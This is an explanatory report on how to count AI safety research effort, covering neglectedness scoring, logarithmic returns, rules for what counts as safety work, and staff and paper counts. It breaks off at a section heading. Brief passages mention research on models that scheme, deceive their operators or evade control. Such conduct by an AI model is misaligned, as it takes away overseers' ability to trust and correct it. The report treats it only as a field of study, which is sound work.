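# How much mainstream machine learning adds to AI safety research, and how to count it

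## Why the size of the AI safety effort matters

AI safety research is research that helps keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. It includes interpretability, which examines the inside of trained models to find out how they arrive at their outputs, and evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave. It also includes work on training methods that bring a model's behaviour closer to what its developers intended. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. The two overlap, since a training method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful.

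Mainstream machine learning is academic and industrial research done outside organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It is far larger than the safety field, and safety researchers borrow from it constantly. Yet estimates of how much effort goes into AI safety usually count only people or organisations under the AI safety label. Such estimates leave out an academic who makes neural networks easier to inspect for medical use, even if a safety team later adopts her method.

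Donors choosing between causes and researchers choosing careers use counts of the people and money in AI safety to judge how much one more person or dollar would achieve. A common rule of thumb is that an addition achieves more where few others work. This rule has been especially influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. If the count is too low, the rule makes AI safety look more promising than it is.

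### Direct effort, indirect effort and the stock

Direct effort is work by people who deliberately aim at a problem. Indirect effort is work that people do for other reasons and that also helps to solve it. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, draws this distinction in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* and illustrates it with ageing. Few institutes try to prevent the physical causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole is enormous, and parts of it answer questions or develop methods that ageing researchers need. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing has probably come from this indirect work, even though it is badly targeted.

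A spillover is an unintended benefit or harm that research in one field brings to another. Indirect effort helps AI safety through beneficial spillovers. Harmful spillovers also matter, because a mainstream result that makes models more capable may also lead to dangerous systems sooner.

Because effort accumulates over time, it is easy to confuse the work done in a single year with the effort stock, which is all the relevant work done so far. A year's work is usually measured in full-time equivalents (an FTE is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers who add up to that). A field in which 100 people have worked for ten years and a field in which 1,000 people have worked for one year both have a stock of 1,000 person-years, although the second has ten times as many people today.

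Whether to measure current or cumulative effort depends on the problem. 80,000 Hours points out in a note to *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that malaria nets last about two years, so the relevant figure for nets is what donors spend within a two-year period. A malaria vaccine is a one-off solution, so the relevant figure is everything spent over the whole history of the research. AI safety research is mostly like the vaccine. Once somebody has found a good way to detect deception in a model, nobody has to find it again as long as it still works on newer models. The quantity to estimate is therefore cumulative effort, but most published counts give the number of people working in a particular year.

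### The three-factor formula

Nobody can easily estimate the good that one more person would do on a problem as large as AI risk. 80,000 Hours therefore breaks the quantity into three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The first factor is scale, or how much better the world would be if the problem went away. The second is solvability, which 80,000 Hours measures by the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, the proportional increase in resources that one extra person represents, which is large when few people work on the problem. When the three factors are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel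 and leave good done per extra person.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a complete solution is worth 1,000,000 units of good, so each percentage point is worth 10,000. Suppose also that doubling the effort solves 10% of the problem, or 0.1 of a percentage point for each 1% of extra effort. If 1,000 people are working on the problem, adding one increases the effort by 0.1%, which is worth 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 units. If 10,000 people are working on it and the other two factors stay the same, adding one is worth 10 units, so a tenfold error in the headcount causes a tenfold error in the estimate.

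80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point difference means a tenfold difference, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. Three rows of its neglectedness table follow.

| Crowdedness score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |

A high crowdedness score means that a field is neglected, despite the name. If the spending and staff columns give different scores, the lower one applies, because that column accounts for most of the resources. 80,000 Hours has "a reasonable level of confidence" in a ranking when two problems' total scores differ by four points or more, a hundredfold difference, and regards a gap of three or less as closer to a toss-up. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only when others have overlooked a problem for bad reasons.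 A field may be neglected because sensible people looked at it and saw nothing useful to do.

The table deliberately leaves out indirect effort. An earlier version of the framework also counted resources that might solve a problem by accident, but 80,000 Hours said when it announced its rewrite that this had proved impractical. It maintains that the solvability score makes up for the omission. That depends on how people arrive at the score, and people often cite the headcount without it.

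### Why the next researcher is worth less in a larger field

The worked example held solvability fixed while the field grew tenfold, which amounts to an assumption about diminishing returns. Researchers tend to take the easy and valuable problems first, and whoever comes later finds harder ones. The usual way to put this into numbers is logarithmic returns, the assumption that each doubling of the effort stock brings the same amount of progress. Write V for the value of all progress so far, S for the effort stock and *a* for a constant that reflects how important and how solvable the problem is. Then

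V = a ln S

Doubling the stock adds a ln 2S − a ln S = a ln 2, whatever S was to begin with. The marginal return, the progress made by one additional unit of effort, is the slope of the curve:

dV/dS = a/S

This is the three-factor formula again, with scale and solvability inside *a* and neglectedness as 1/S.

If the 1,000 people in the earlier example have worked for one year each, S is 1,000 person-years. A doubling solves 10% of the problem, worth 100,000 units, so *a* is 100,000 divided by ln 2, or about 144,000. The next person-year then adds about 144 units. Once the stock has reached 2,000, the next person-year adds about 72. The three-factor calculation gave 100 units because it averaged over the whole doubling. Doubling the stock halves the value of the next researcher, whatever the value of *a*. Nobody knows *a* for AI safety, but the ratio of the true stock to the counted one is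 enough to work out how badly a miscount distorts the value of the next researcher.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on the theory of logarithmic returns at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one. He considers it a decent first approximation for fields that contain many different problems. The main evidence is indirect. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear over time, because the logarithm of an exponential function is linear. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that science behaves this way, with first-rate discoveries arriving at a steady rate while resources multiplied. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that it is unclear how much of this is because the easy drugs were developed first.

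The logarithmic approximation is weakest for very young fields, and AI safety was one until recently. Cotton-Barratt expects early returns to be higher than the logarithm implies, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler. Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in new ones. If progress follows the square root of the stock, doubling the stock cuts the marginal return by about 29% instead of half, so an undercount matters less. 80,000 Hours also allows for increasing returns in a field of fewer than about 100 people, because each newcomer may make the others more productive, in which case a low headcount would not be a reason to join.

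### Small counts and the case for priority

Early counts of AI safety researchers fell in that range. The 80,000 Hours figure in 2017 was "fewer than 100 people in the world" working on how to make AI safe. Robert Wiblin gave this estimate in a profile for the organisation and contrasted it with the billions going into making AI more powerful. In 2019 the organisation wrote that less than $50 million a year went to "the field of AI safety or work specifically targeting global catastrophic biorisks". It is unclear from this wording whether the sum covers each field separately or both together. The field looked nearly empty by either measure, since 100 people score 8 on the crowdedness table and $50 million falls between 6 and 8.

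A formula that multiplies stakes by neglectedness strongly favors a high-stakes field with almost nobody in it. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the scores that 80,000 Hours published in 2016 made AI risk, its top-rated area, more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, its lowest. Neglectedness was only one of three factors in the scores, but it was the one with an easily repeated number, the field's headcount. By 2022 the headcount had risen to around 300, and *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 80,000 Hours profile of that year, still used it in arguing that the problem might be the most pressing in the world.

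Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, had himself found such numbers persuasive. In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he opened with the 2017 and 2019 figures and concluded that they were underestimates because they left out relevant research by people with no connection to effective altruism. He also quoted an estimate by Seb Farquhar, who had put spending at $9.09 million in 2018 and noted in a footnote that the total excluded anyone working on verification, auditing, transparency and similar topics "for other reasons".

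Leech's argument starts from how small the self-described safety field was, even beside a single academic subfield. Some capabilities research overlaps with work on making present-day systems safe. A system that breaks when its input contains a little noise is both dangerous and not very useful, for example, so people with either motive will try to fix it. Some of the work on present-day systems will in turn help with far more advanced ones. Leech reasoned that if even a modest part of academic AI research counts on these grounds, the total could match what the self-described field was producing, and he built a rough model to show this. He said he had low confidence in the individual numbers, but the objection to the headcounts requires only that there is a great deal of omitted work and that some of it helps.

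The headcounts have grown since then. In its problem profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. A 2025 analysis found 1,100, but 80,000 Hours suspects this was an undercount because the analysis included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as AI safety. The 80,000 Hours guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 people work specifically on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and control (keeping them in check if they do not).

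Writers still make this argument even though the numbers have risen. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, offers "only a few thousand people" as a reason to give AI risks priority, and compares them with the much larger workforce on climate change. 80,000 Hours raises a doubt about the 2025 figure, but it doesn't address Leech's objection. It concerns people who work directly on AI risk at organisations without the AI safety label, and a more careful headcount would find them. Leech was talking about people who don't work on AI risk at all but whose results help anyway.

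If mainstream research has added as much to the stock of AI safety work as direct effort has, then under logarithmic returns the next researcher is worth half of what the headcount implies. If it has added nine times as much, the next researcher is worth a tenth. On the 80,000 Hours scale, that tenfold drop is a loss of two points, which is enough to decide between two closely ranked causes but not to erase a thousandfold lead. Leech doubted that counting mainstream research would lower AI safety's ranking, because even the enlarged field was tiny compared with investment in capabilities. But he was judging the cause as a whole, and someone deciding whether to join it needs to know what one more person adds. The questions for this report are therefore whether leaving out mainstream work misstates the stock of AI safety effort and, if so, whether that changes the value of one more researcher.

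## Choosing what counts as AI safety work

Whether a count of AI safety work is complete depends on how the person counting defines that work. They might define it by the researcher's employer, the work's stated aim, its topic, or whether safety researchers later relied on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundary of a research field also influences who collaborates with whom and whose views are heard in political debates.

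### Four rules for inclusion

An employer rule counts everyone at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It needs only a list of organisations and an estimate of the staff at each, so one person can apply it from public websites and others can check the result. But it misses people who do AI safety work elsewhere, and includes staff at the listed organisations who do something else.

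Riedel and Deibel (2020) ran into this problem with papers when they compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. It collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They aimed for full coverage only of organisations with a safety focus. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, noticed that the database included AugMix, a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, but not another robustness paper that Hendrycks had published in the same year, which had four times as many citations. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Which papers are counted can also change the trend. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of technical papers in the database fell by about a third among the safety organisations but by only about a tenth among all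 authors, although coverage of authors outside those organisations was patchy.

An aim rule counts work intended to reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad version, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems belongs to the field. This version includes research on bias, privacy and misinformation, which many safety researchers treat as marginal. *AI Safety World*, an online map of the field, is stricter. An entry must aim to reduce existential risk from AI and must have produced something towards that goal.

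The case for an aim rule is that people who know what they want to achieve choose their problems accordingly. The rule includes academics whom a list of safety organisations would miss, and excludes those organisations' unrelated projects. But applying it requires reading the papers or asking the authors, and stated aims are unreliable evidence. Applicants for safety funding have a reason to claim a safety motive. Other researchers work in places where talk of transformative AI would seem too weird. Riedel and Deibel did not want to exclude a paper merely because its authors did not mention it.

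A topic rule counts work on certain subjects, regardless of who did it or why. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) uses one for a bibliography. A paper should be about a global risk that could kill roughly ten million people or more, but it need not contain the phrase "existential risk". The rule's advantage is that it treats researchers who do the same work alike. Applying it used to take a keyword search and a lot of reading, and AI models have made the reading easier. The post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that a newcomer to the field built with an AI model as a side project. Someone still has to choose the topics, and a broad list admits a lot of work that helps nobody in safety. One commenter on Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, believed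 that over 90% of research on explaining AI systems had very little value for understanding how they work. He thought most of it was meant to increase users' trust.

A use rule counts whatever safety researchers later relied on. It comes closest to the effort stock, which is supposed to contain the work that has helped. Leech proposed something similar when he defined AI safety as anything that helps to solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), though his definition also covers helpful work that nobody has used yet. Of the four rules, a use rule takes the most work to apply. Only citations from safety research count, so a paper's total citations can't be used. Riedel reported that following citation trails turned up too few new papers per hour of work and required technical expertise that he and Deibel lacked. The rule also works only in retrospect, since researchers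 have had little time to build on recent papers, and it misses tools that people use without citing them.

### Five test cases

The table applies the rules to five cases. "Aim" means keeping advanced AI from causing severe harm. The topic list includes robustness, alignment methods and verification (proving mathematically that a system has some property). The hospital engineer is based on the radiology commenter. The verification centre resembles Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which Leech found working on many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

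| Case | Employer | Aim | Topic | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group working on safety without the label | Out | In, if its members state the aim | In | In where safety researchers built on its work |
| Language-model researcher who splits time between benchmarks and alignment methods | All or nothing, depending on the employer | The alignment share | The alignment share, plus any benchmarks on listed topics | Either share, if safety researchers used it |
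| Engineer fixing robustness failures in hospital radiology software | Out | Out | In | Out, unless the fix spreads |
| Verification centre that never mentions general AI | In only if it uses the label | Out | In | In where safety researchers use its methods |
| Administrator at a safety organisation | In | In if one counts jobs, out if one counts research | Out | Out |

A topic rule that includes robustness also counts a large amount of ordinary commercial engineering, most of which is never shared outside the company that paid for it. The engineer, for example, was building extra models to detect unusual images and to check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. He also argued that every major company that deploys machine learning struggles with similar failures. The topic rule is therefore better for finding work that might count than for measuring how much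 that work contributes to AI safety.

Stanford's centre has "AI Safety" in its name, so a count by label includes it. A count by aim excludes it if the aim has to concern advanced AI, but would include it on the broad aim that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. That broad aim would also include the hospital engineer if he sees his job as preventing harm to patients. Two people can therefore both count by aim and get very different totals.

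### Motive against content

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* required research to be "motivated by, and substantively informing" the safety of transformative AI. Riedel and Steinhardt argued at length in the comments about what should count. Steinhardt asked why the list left out well-known verification papers from Zico Kolter's research group. Riedel added them, but expected to remove them at the next review because he thought they were too concerned with near-term problems. He judged papers, including Hendrycks's, by whether the work would still have happened if nobody did research for the sake of transformative AI safety.

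Steinhardt replied that the list would then have to exclude about half of its DeepMind papers too, because they covered almost the same topics and some built on the papers in question. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of them. Steinhardt also thought the test unreasonably strict. He said that somebody would probably have written similar papers within three years, but that most of the listed papers from DeepMind and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would also fail the test. Outsiders cannot see motives, so they tend to infer them from an organisation's brand.

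He then imagined a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety non-profit, working on verification without interesting anyone in academia. He suspected that its papers would have met the criteria. Verification had actually caught on in academia because two early papers, one of which he had co-written, gave other researchers a way forward. He thought this was strictly better than the imaginary case, yet the criteria favoured MIRI. Riedel replied that the imaginary papers shouldn't have made the list either. He also explained that by "motivated" he meant that the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on transformative AI safety, which is a judgement about content rather than the author's altruism. Much of the disagreement was therefore about who had the time and expertise to make that judgement. Riedel was running the database as a side project, and said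 that as a layman he could not tell from the abstracts which papers were notable.

A better argument for considering motive comes from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Commenting on Leech's post, he thought that alignment probably requires really focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. Someone who needs a radiology model to work, however sincere, stops when it works and never gets to the harder question of whether a far more capable system would deceive its operators.

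Verification is a good example. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that formal methods can only show that a program meets a specification, and that nobody yet has a specification for "doesn't manipulate us". Academics can improve proof techniques for years without anyone writing that specification if nobody sets out to do it. The commenter expected formal methods to become useful for safety only after more research on how to write such specifications.

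Even so, Steinhardt's position is the better rule for deciding what to include. If Shlegeris is right, most mainstream work deserves a low weight, close to zero on some problems. But excluding work because of its motive gives it zero weight on every problem before anyone has looked at what it contains. Motive is still a useful clue when there is no time to read the papers.

### How official statistics draw the line

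Government statisticians have the same difficulty with research budgets. Their international guide, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines research and development (R&D) as actions that people deliberately undertake to generate new knowledge, so purpose is part of the definition. It also recommends classifying government R&D budgets by their primary objective. In its example, a defence ministry pays for all of a project to develop fuel cells for military use. Statisticians classify the project under defence, although the content of the research relates to energy.

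The OECD's statistics on government R&D funding are meant to document what governments are trying to achieve, so it collects them from the funders, who know why they are paying, instead of from the laboratories. When a project has several purposes, such as when a government supports a military aircraft partly to encourage exports, countries may record the secondary purposes but report only the primary one internationally. For an institution that does R&D alongside other things, statisticians estimate what share of its budget is R&D and publish the shares so that others can check them. The language-model researcher who splits her time should be counted the same way. The OECD would in principle leave out the cost of administering research programmes, but it concedes that this cost can be hard to separate and would like countries to report how large it is when they can.

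A primary-objective rule suits a question about government policy. It would be a bad guide to the amount of research that has advanced fuel cells, because it would leave out the military fuel-cell project. Counting AI safety work by its aim similarly leaves out a mainstream tool that a safety team uses every day. Official bodies need more than one boundary even within one subject. The International Energy Agency keeps its own figures for energy research, which cover more topics than the OECD's energy category and include full-scale demonstration projects.

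The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) classifies most of its medical research by content. Software compares the text of each project with lists of scientific terms, and NIH counts the project's full cost in every category it fits. NIH gives the example of an imaginary grant on "Depression in older men with diabetes", which could count under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. NIH does not divide the money among these categories because it knows of no accurate and uniform way to do so. Leaving the grant out of any category would make that category incomplete.

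The drawback is that the category totals can't be added together. The US Government Accountability Office's *National Institutes of Health* (2014) found that the average project may fall into five or six categories, while 3 to 5 percent of projects appear in none. Counting a robustness paper in full as both safety and capabilities research would create the same problem. This is fine for measuring how much work bears on safety, but it would distort any estimate of the ratio between the two fields.

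Research that could help with many things is hard to categorize, even by content. NIH gives the example of basic research on the blood-brain barrier, which matters for drug delivery, cancer treatment and infections but might not appear in every category that later benefits from it. A general technique for inspecting neural networks is similarly hard to categorize. NIH's "Drug Abuse" category is an exception to sorting by content and amounts to an employer rule. Federal drug-control policy requires the category to include all of the National Institute on Drug Abuse's spending and only that spending, so a relevant grant from another institute doesn't count.

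A change in counting rules can look like a change in effort. NIH (2026) changed how it calculated its 2025 figures to reduce double counting across certain funding sources, and warned that some apparent decreases came from the new method. Where the new method made a difference of 2% or more, NIH also recalculated the two previous years. Anyone who widens the definition of AI safety should recalculate earlier years too, or the wider definition will look like growth in the field.

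### Matching the effort to the problem

Counting more kinds of work as AI safety without also broadening the problem being measured gives misleading results. One critic of Leech remarked that it would be weird to call animal welfare well resourced because a huge number of academics study animals, even though some of their findings bear on it. Those academics mostly work on other problems, and only the part of their work that bears on animal welfare belongs in the count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition raises the same issue. If the effort includes research on algorithmic bias, the scale of the problem has to include the harm that biased algorithms do. Comparing everyone who works on any AI harm with the risk of catastrophe alone will make the field look more crowded than it is.

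In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) notes that multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness gives expected value only under certain idealised definitions of the three. In particular, the "increase in resources" has to refer to the same resources throughout, or the terms don't cancel.

In the earlier made-up problem worth 1,000,000 units, doubling the work of 1,000 people solved 10% of it, so one more person was worth 100 units. Suppose those 1,000 people work on the problem directly and mainstream researchers contribute as much as another 1,000 would. If doubling the combined effort of 2,000 would solve 20%, one more person is still worth 100 units (1,000,000 × 20% ÷ 2,000). But combining the 20% with a headcount of 1,000 gives 200 units, twice the right answer, and combining the 10% with a headcount of 2,000 gives 50. An undercount therefore exaggerates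 the value of the next researcher when the solvability estimate covers all the work on the problem and the headcount covers only part of it. If both cover only direct work, leaving out mainstream researchers doesn't distort the result.

The problem can also be defined too broadly for the decision at hand. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes counting the effort that goes into a particular solution. Its example is nuclear war, where prevention and preparation together receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but only a small fraction goes to work such as finding food that could grow without sunlight. By the same reasoning, having a thousand people in AI safety would not be reassuring if hardly any of them worked on a part that the whole effort needs.

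However, the boundary can also be too narrow. A commenter on that post who worked in biotechnology was applying to a start-up that made sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target. Almost no other companies made aptamer sensors, but many made other laboratory tests that competed with them. An approach to AI safety can seem neglected in the same way when other people are solving the same problem by different means, so the boundary should include every approach that could do the same job.

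### Which rule for which purpose

A safety team that wants to hire should search by research topic rather than from a list of safety organisations, which would mostly turn up people who already have safety jobs. Someone who has spent five years on robustness in radiology may have exactly the skills the team needs.

For a funder choosing between proposals, the project's aim is more useful, as long as somebody also checks the content. Much mainstream work will go ahead without the funder's money, and a research group that intends to solve a safety problem is more likely to continue after its results become publishable or profitable. For a donor who wants to compare safety organisations, even a list of research selected by employer is enough, and Riedel and Deibel built theirs partly to help such donors.

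When comparing causes, it is most important to count work the same way in each. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out in reply to Leech that most causes receive outside help, so counting it lowers AI safety's rank only if AI safety receives more of it than other causes do. It would be unfair to count mainstream machine learning towards AI safety but not general biology towards pandemics. One can either count only work aimed directly at the problem in every cause, and estimate solvability on the same basis, or try to include outside help in all of them.

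The employer and aim rules are useless for estimating what mainstream research has added to the stock, because each excludes almost all mainstream work by definition and so gives an answer close to zero whatever the facts are. The practical course is to use topic to find candidates, then check in a sample of them how much safety researchers relied on the work. The OECD recommends something similar for surveys of business R&D, in which statisticians include every firm they know or strongly suspect does research, then sample all the others to find the ones they missed.

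A bad choice of rule usually shows in the results. If a company renames its reliability group "AI safety" and the total rises although nobody's work has changed, the count depends too heavily on labels. Near-identical papers of which only some are counted, like the ones Steinhardt found, suggest the same fault. If safety researchers find hardly any useful work in a random sample of what a topic rule admits, the list of topics is too long. And if a count by use shows mainstream contributions falling sharply in the last year or two, it's probably because nobody has had time to build on the recent work.

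## Counting people and papers

The 2025 figure of 1,100 people, which 80,000 Hours suspects is too low, comes from an employer count. Others have counted conference papers, journal articles, preprints and company publications. Their totals range from hundreds to tens of thousands, partly because they measure different things.

### Staff at safety organisations

Stephen McAleese published the 2025 headcount on the Effective Altruism Forum. He looked for safety organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and writes reports, then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. His technical list has 70 entries, 68 of which he treated as active in 2025, with 620 FTEs in total. A separate list for policy, governance and advocacy has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

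The largest technical entry is the UK's AI Security Institute with 50. Anthropic has 40, and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, has 31. The list also includes some university groups, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety with 20. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical staff numbers from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year.

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected in the comments that this really counted people who work at AI safety organisations. From his experience of academia, he thought it left out many people, some of whom worked full-time on safety, and that they outnumbered the listed staff who do other things. McAleese agreed, and said he might add an "other" category for people such as language-model researchers who spend part of their time on alignment. He had already said, in a comment on *What happened to the "only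 400 people work in AI safety"*, that he suspected safety work in academia was growing faster than the new organisations.

Individual entries are also unreliable. The same commenter estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed, and noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks McAleese had in mind. The technical table lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Some of these mistakes raise the total and others lower it, but they are small compared with the number of people who work outside the listed organisations.

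The growth rate is probably too low. McAleese's table gives each organisation a founding year and only one staff estimate, so his yearly series seems to count each organisation's 2025 staff from the year it opened. That would give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010 and make the early field look too big. McAleese separately estimated that there were 300 technical FTEs in 2022. Reaching 620 three years later takes growth of about 27% a year, though he may also have searched more thoroughly the second time.

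### Papers at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 onwards into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covered only misalignment and the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It excluded papers on fairness, false statements by models and the reliability of ordinary systems. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

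| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year, so the 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML. Those two accepted almost as many papers in 2026 as all three did in 2025, and more of them were about safety.

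In a second pass, a program searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked the matches. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to at least one of these. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had one, or 16%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* concludes that most of the field's growth is coming from researchers outside the dedicated organisations.

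The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the number of connected papers from 150 to about 167, and their share to between 17% and 18%. The list of names may also be incomplete, and the search would treat any safety group missing from it as an outsider. But a paper counts as connected if it thanks a safety funder, so the 150 include papers by university researchers whose only connection is a grant. Even allowing generously for error, a large majority of the safety papers at these conferences come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

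If 620 people account for 150 of every 954 papers, scaling up by this ratio gives about 3,900 technical FTEs for the whole field, which is probably too high. The calculation assumes that people inside and outside the safety organisations write equally many conference papers for each year of safety work. But academics need conference papers for their careers, while much of the work at safety organisations appears as reports, blog posts or preprints that nobody submits to a conference. The true figure could still be several times 620.

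Six topics make up almost nine-tenths of the papers. Interpretability is the largest with 657, followed by alignment training with 457. Another 298 papers are on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, and 286 are on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. There are 199 on safeguards and 164 on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

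Some of the topics closest to catastrophic risk hardly appear. There are 55 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 34 on scheming and deception, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. There are 9 on control, 5 on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result) and 3 on biological risk. The remaining topics are monitoring (53), safety with several AI systems (45), agent foundations (27), policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8) and AI welfare (2). These counts roughly fit Shlegeris's claim that people with other goals seldom help with the core problems. However, a topic can also be rare at conferences because the people who work on it publish elsewhere.

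### How far to trust a model's classification

Silva (2026) did a similar count in *Whose Safety?* to test the paper's argument that the dominant idea of AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. The count covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the same three conferences, a fourth general AI conference, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

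The shares are close to those in the table above. Both counts give 1.5% for 2023, and 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly the same list of safety topics, so they could share the same mistakes.

Silva also checked the labels. One model had first picked out any paper that might be about safety or ethics, and another had classified that concern as central to the paper or only a side note. When a Gemma model from Google repeated both steps on samples, its labels matched the originals 98% of the time for the first step and 85% for the second. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for the first step and only 0.46 for the second. A human reader reviewed 131 disagreements between the models, from these and other steps, and agreed with the original label in 96.

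Models can therefore identify papers related to safety quite consistently, but they are less consistent about which ones are mainly about safety. Only 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates for the safety class remained after that second decision, so a more lenient judge could have reported up to 45% more safety papers.

### Wider searches

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much wider definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do with minimal side effects once people use them. This covers robustness, explanations of AI decisions, bias, testing, user training and more. Staff at Georgetown labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, such as keyword matches, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It used these rules to label a far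 larger set of articles and trained a classifier on those labels.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022. A later edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation with ETO's figures for AI as a whole gives between 1.8 and 1.9 million articles, so safety's share is now about 3%. The three periods overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

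The increase from 45,000 to 56,000 articles is also not a reliable measure of growth. American authors contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, but to only 11,829 in the newer and presumably busier period. American safety research probably didn't shrink. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions that the new edition uses more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which more likely explains the drop.

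ETO's total also includes many articles that most safety researchers would not recognise as part of their field. Robert Bosch, the German engineering and car parts company, has 93 articles in it, more than the chipmaker Nvidia. Yet ETO's wide definition also misses some work that safety researchers would count under the narrow one. ETO leaves out research agendas, and its definition makes it harder to include public policy or papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. Much of the safety field's early theoretical work was of that kind. ETO also covers only articles in English and warns that its classifier sometimes flags unrelated articles.

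Another way to search widely is to look for the field's vocabulary. A 2026 history of AI safety on the forum LessWrong includes a count of papers on arXiv, the server where many machine learning researchers post their work before or instead of formally publishing it. One combined search for phrases specific to safety found 351 papers from 2021, 427 from 2022, 890 from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025.

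The compiler first searched for each topic separately and added up the results, which counted many papers several times. The search term "interpretability" matched almost everything in general machine learning, and dropping it cut the number of interpretability papers severalfold. The combined search counts each paper once, but it still finds only authors who use the right phrases. Phrases often spread later than the research they describe, so part of the increase since 2021 comes from researchers adopting the vocabulary.

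*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used citations instead. It started with about 350 safety papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers, about half as many as the phrase search found for 2021 to 2025 alone. Its coverage depends on the starting papers and is thin for 2020 and 2021.

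Both methods are good at finding people already in contact with the safety field, but they would miss an academic who makes neural networks easier to inspect for medical use, unless she used safety vocabulary or cited safety papers.

### What AI companies publish and what they keep

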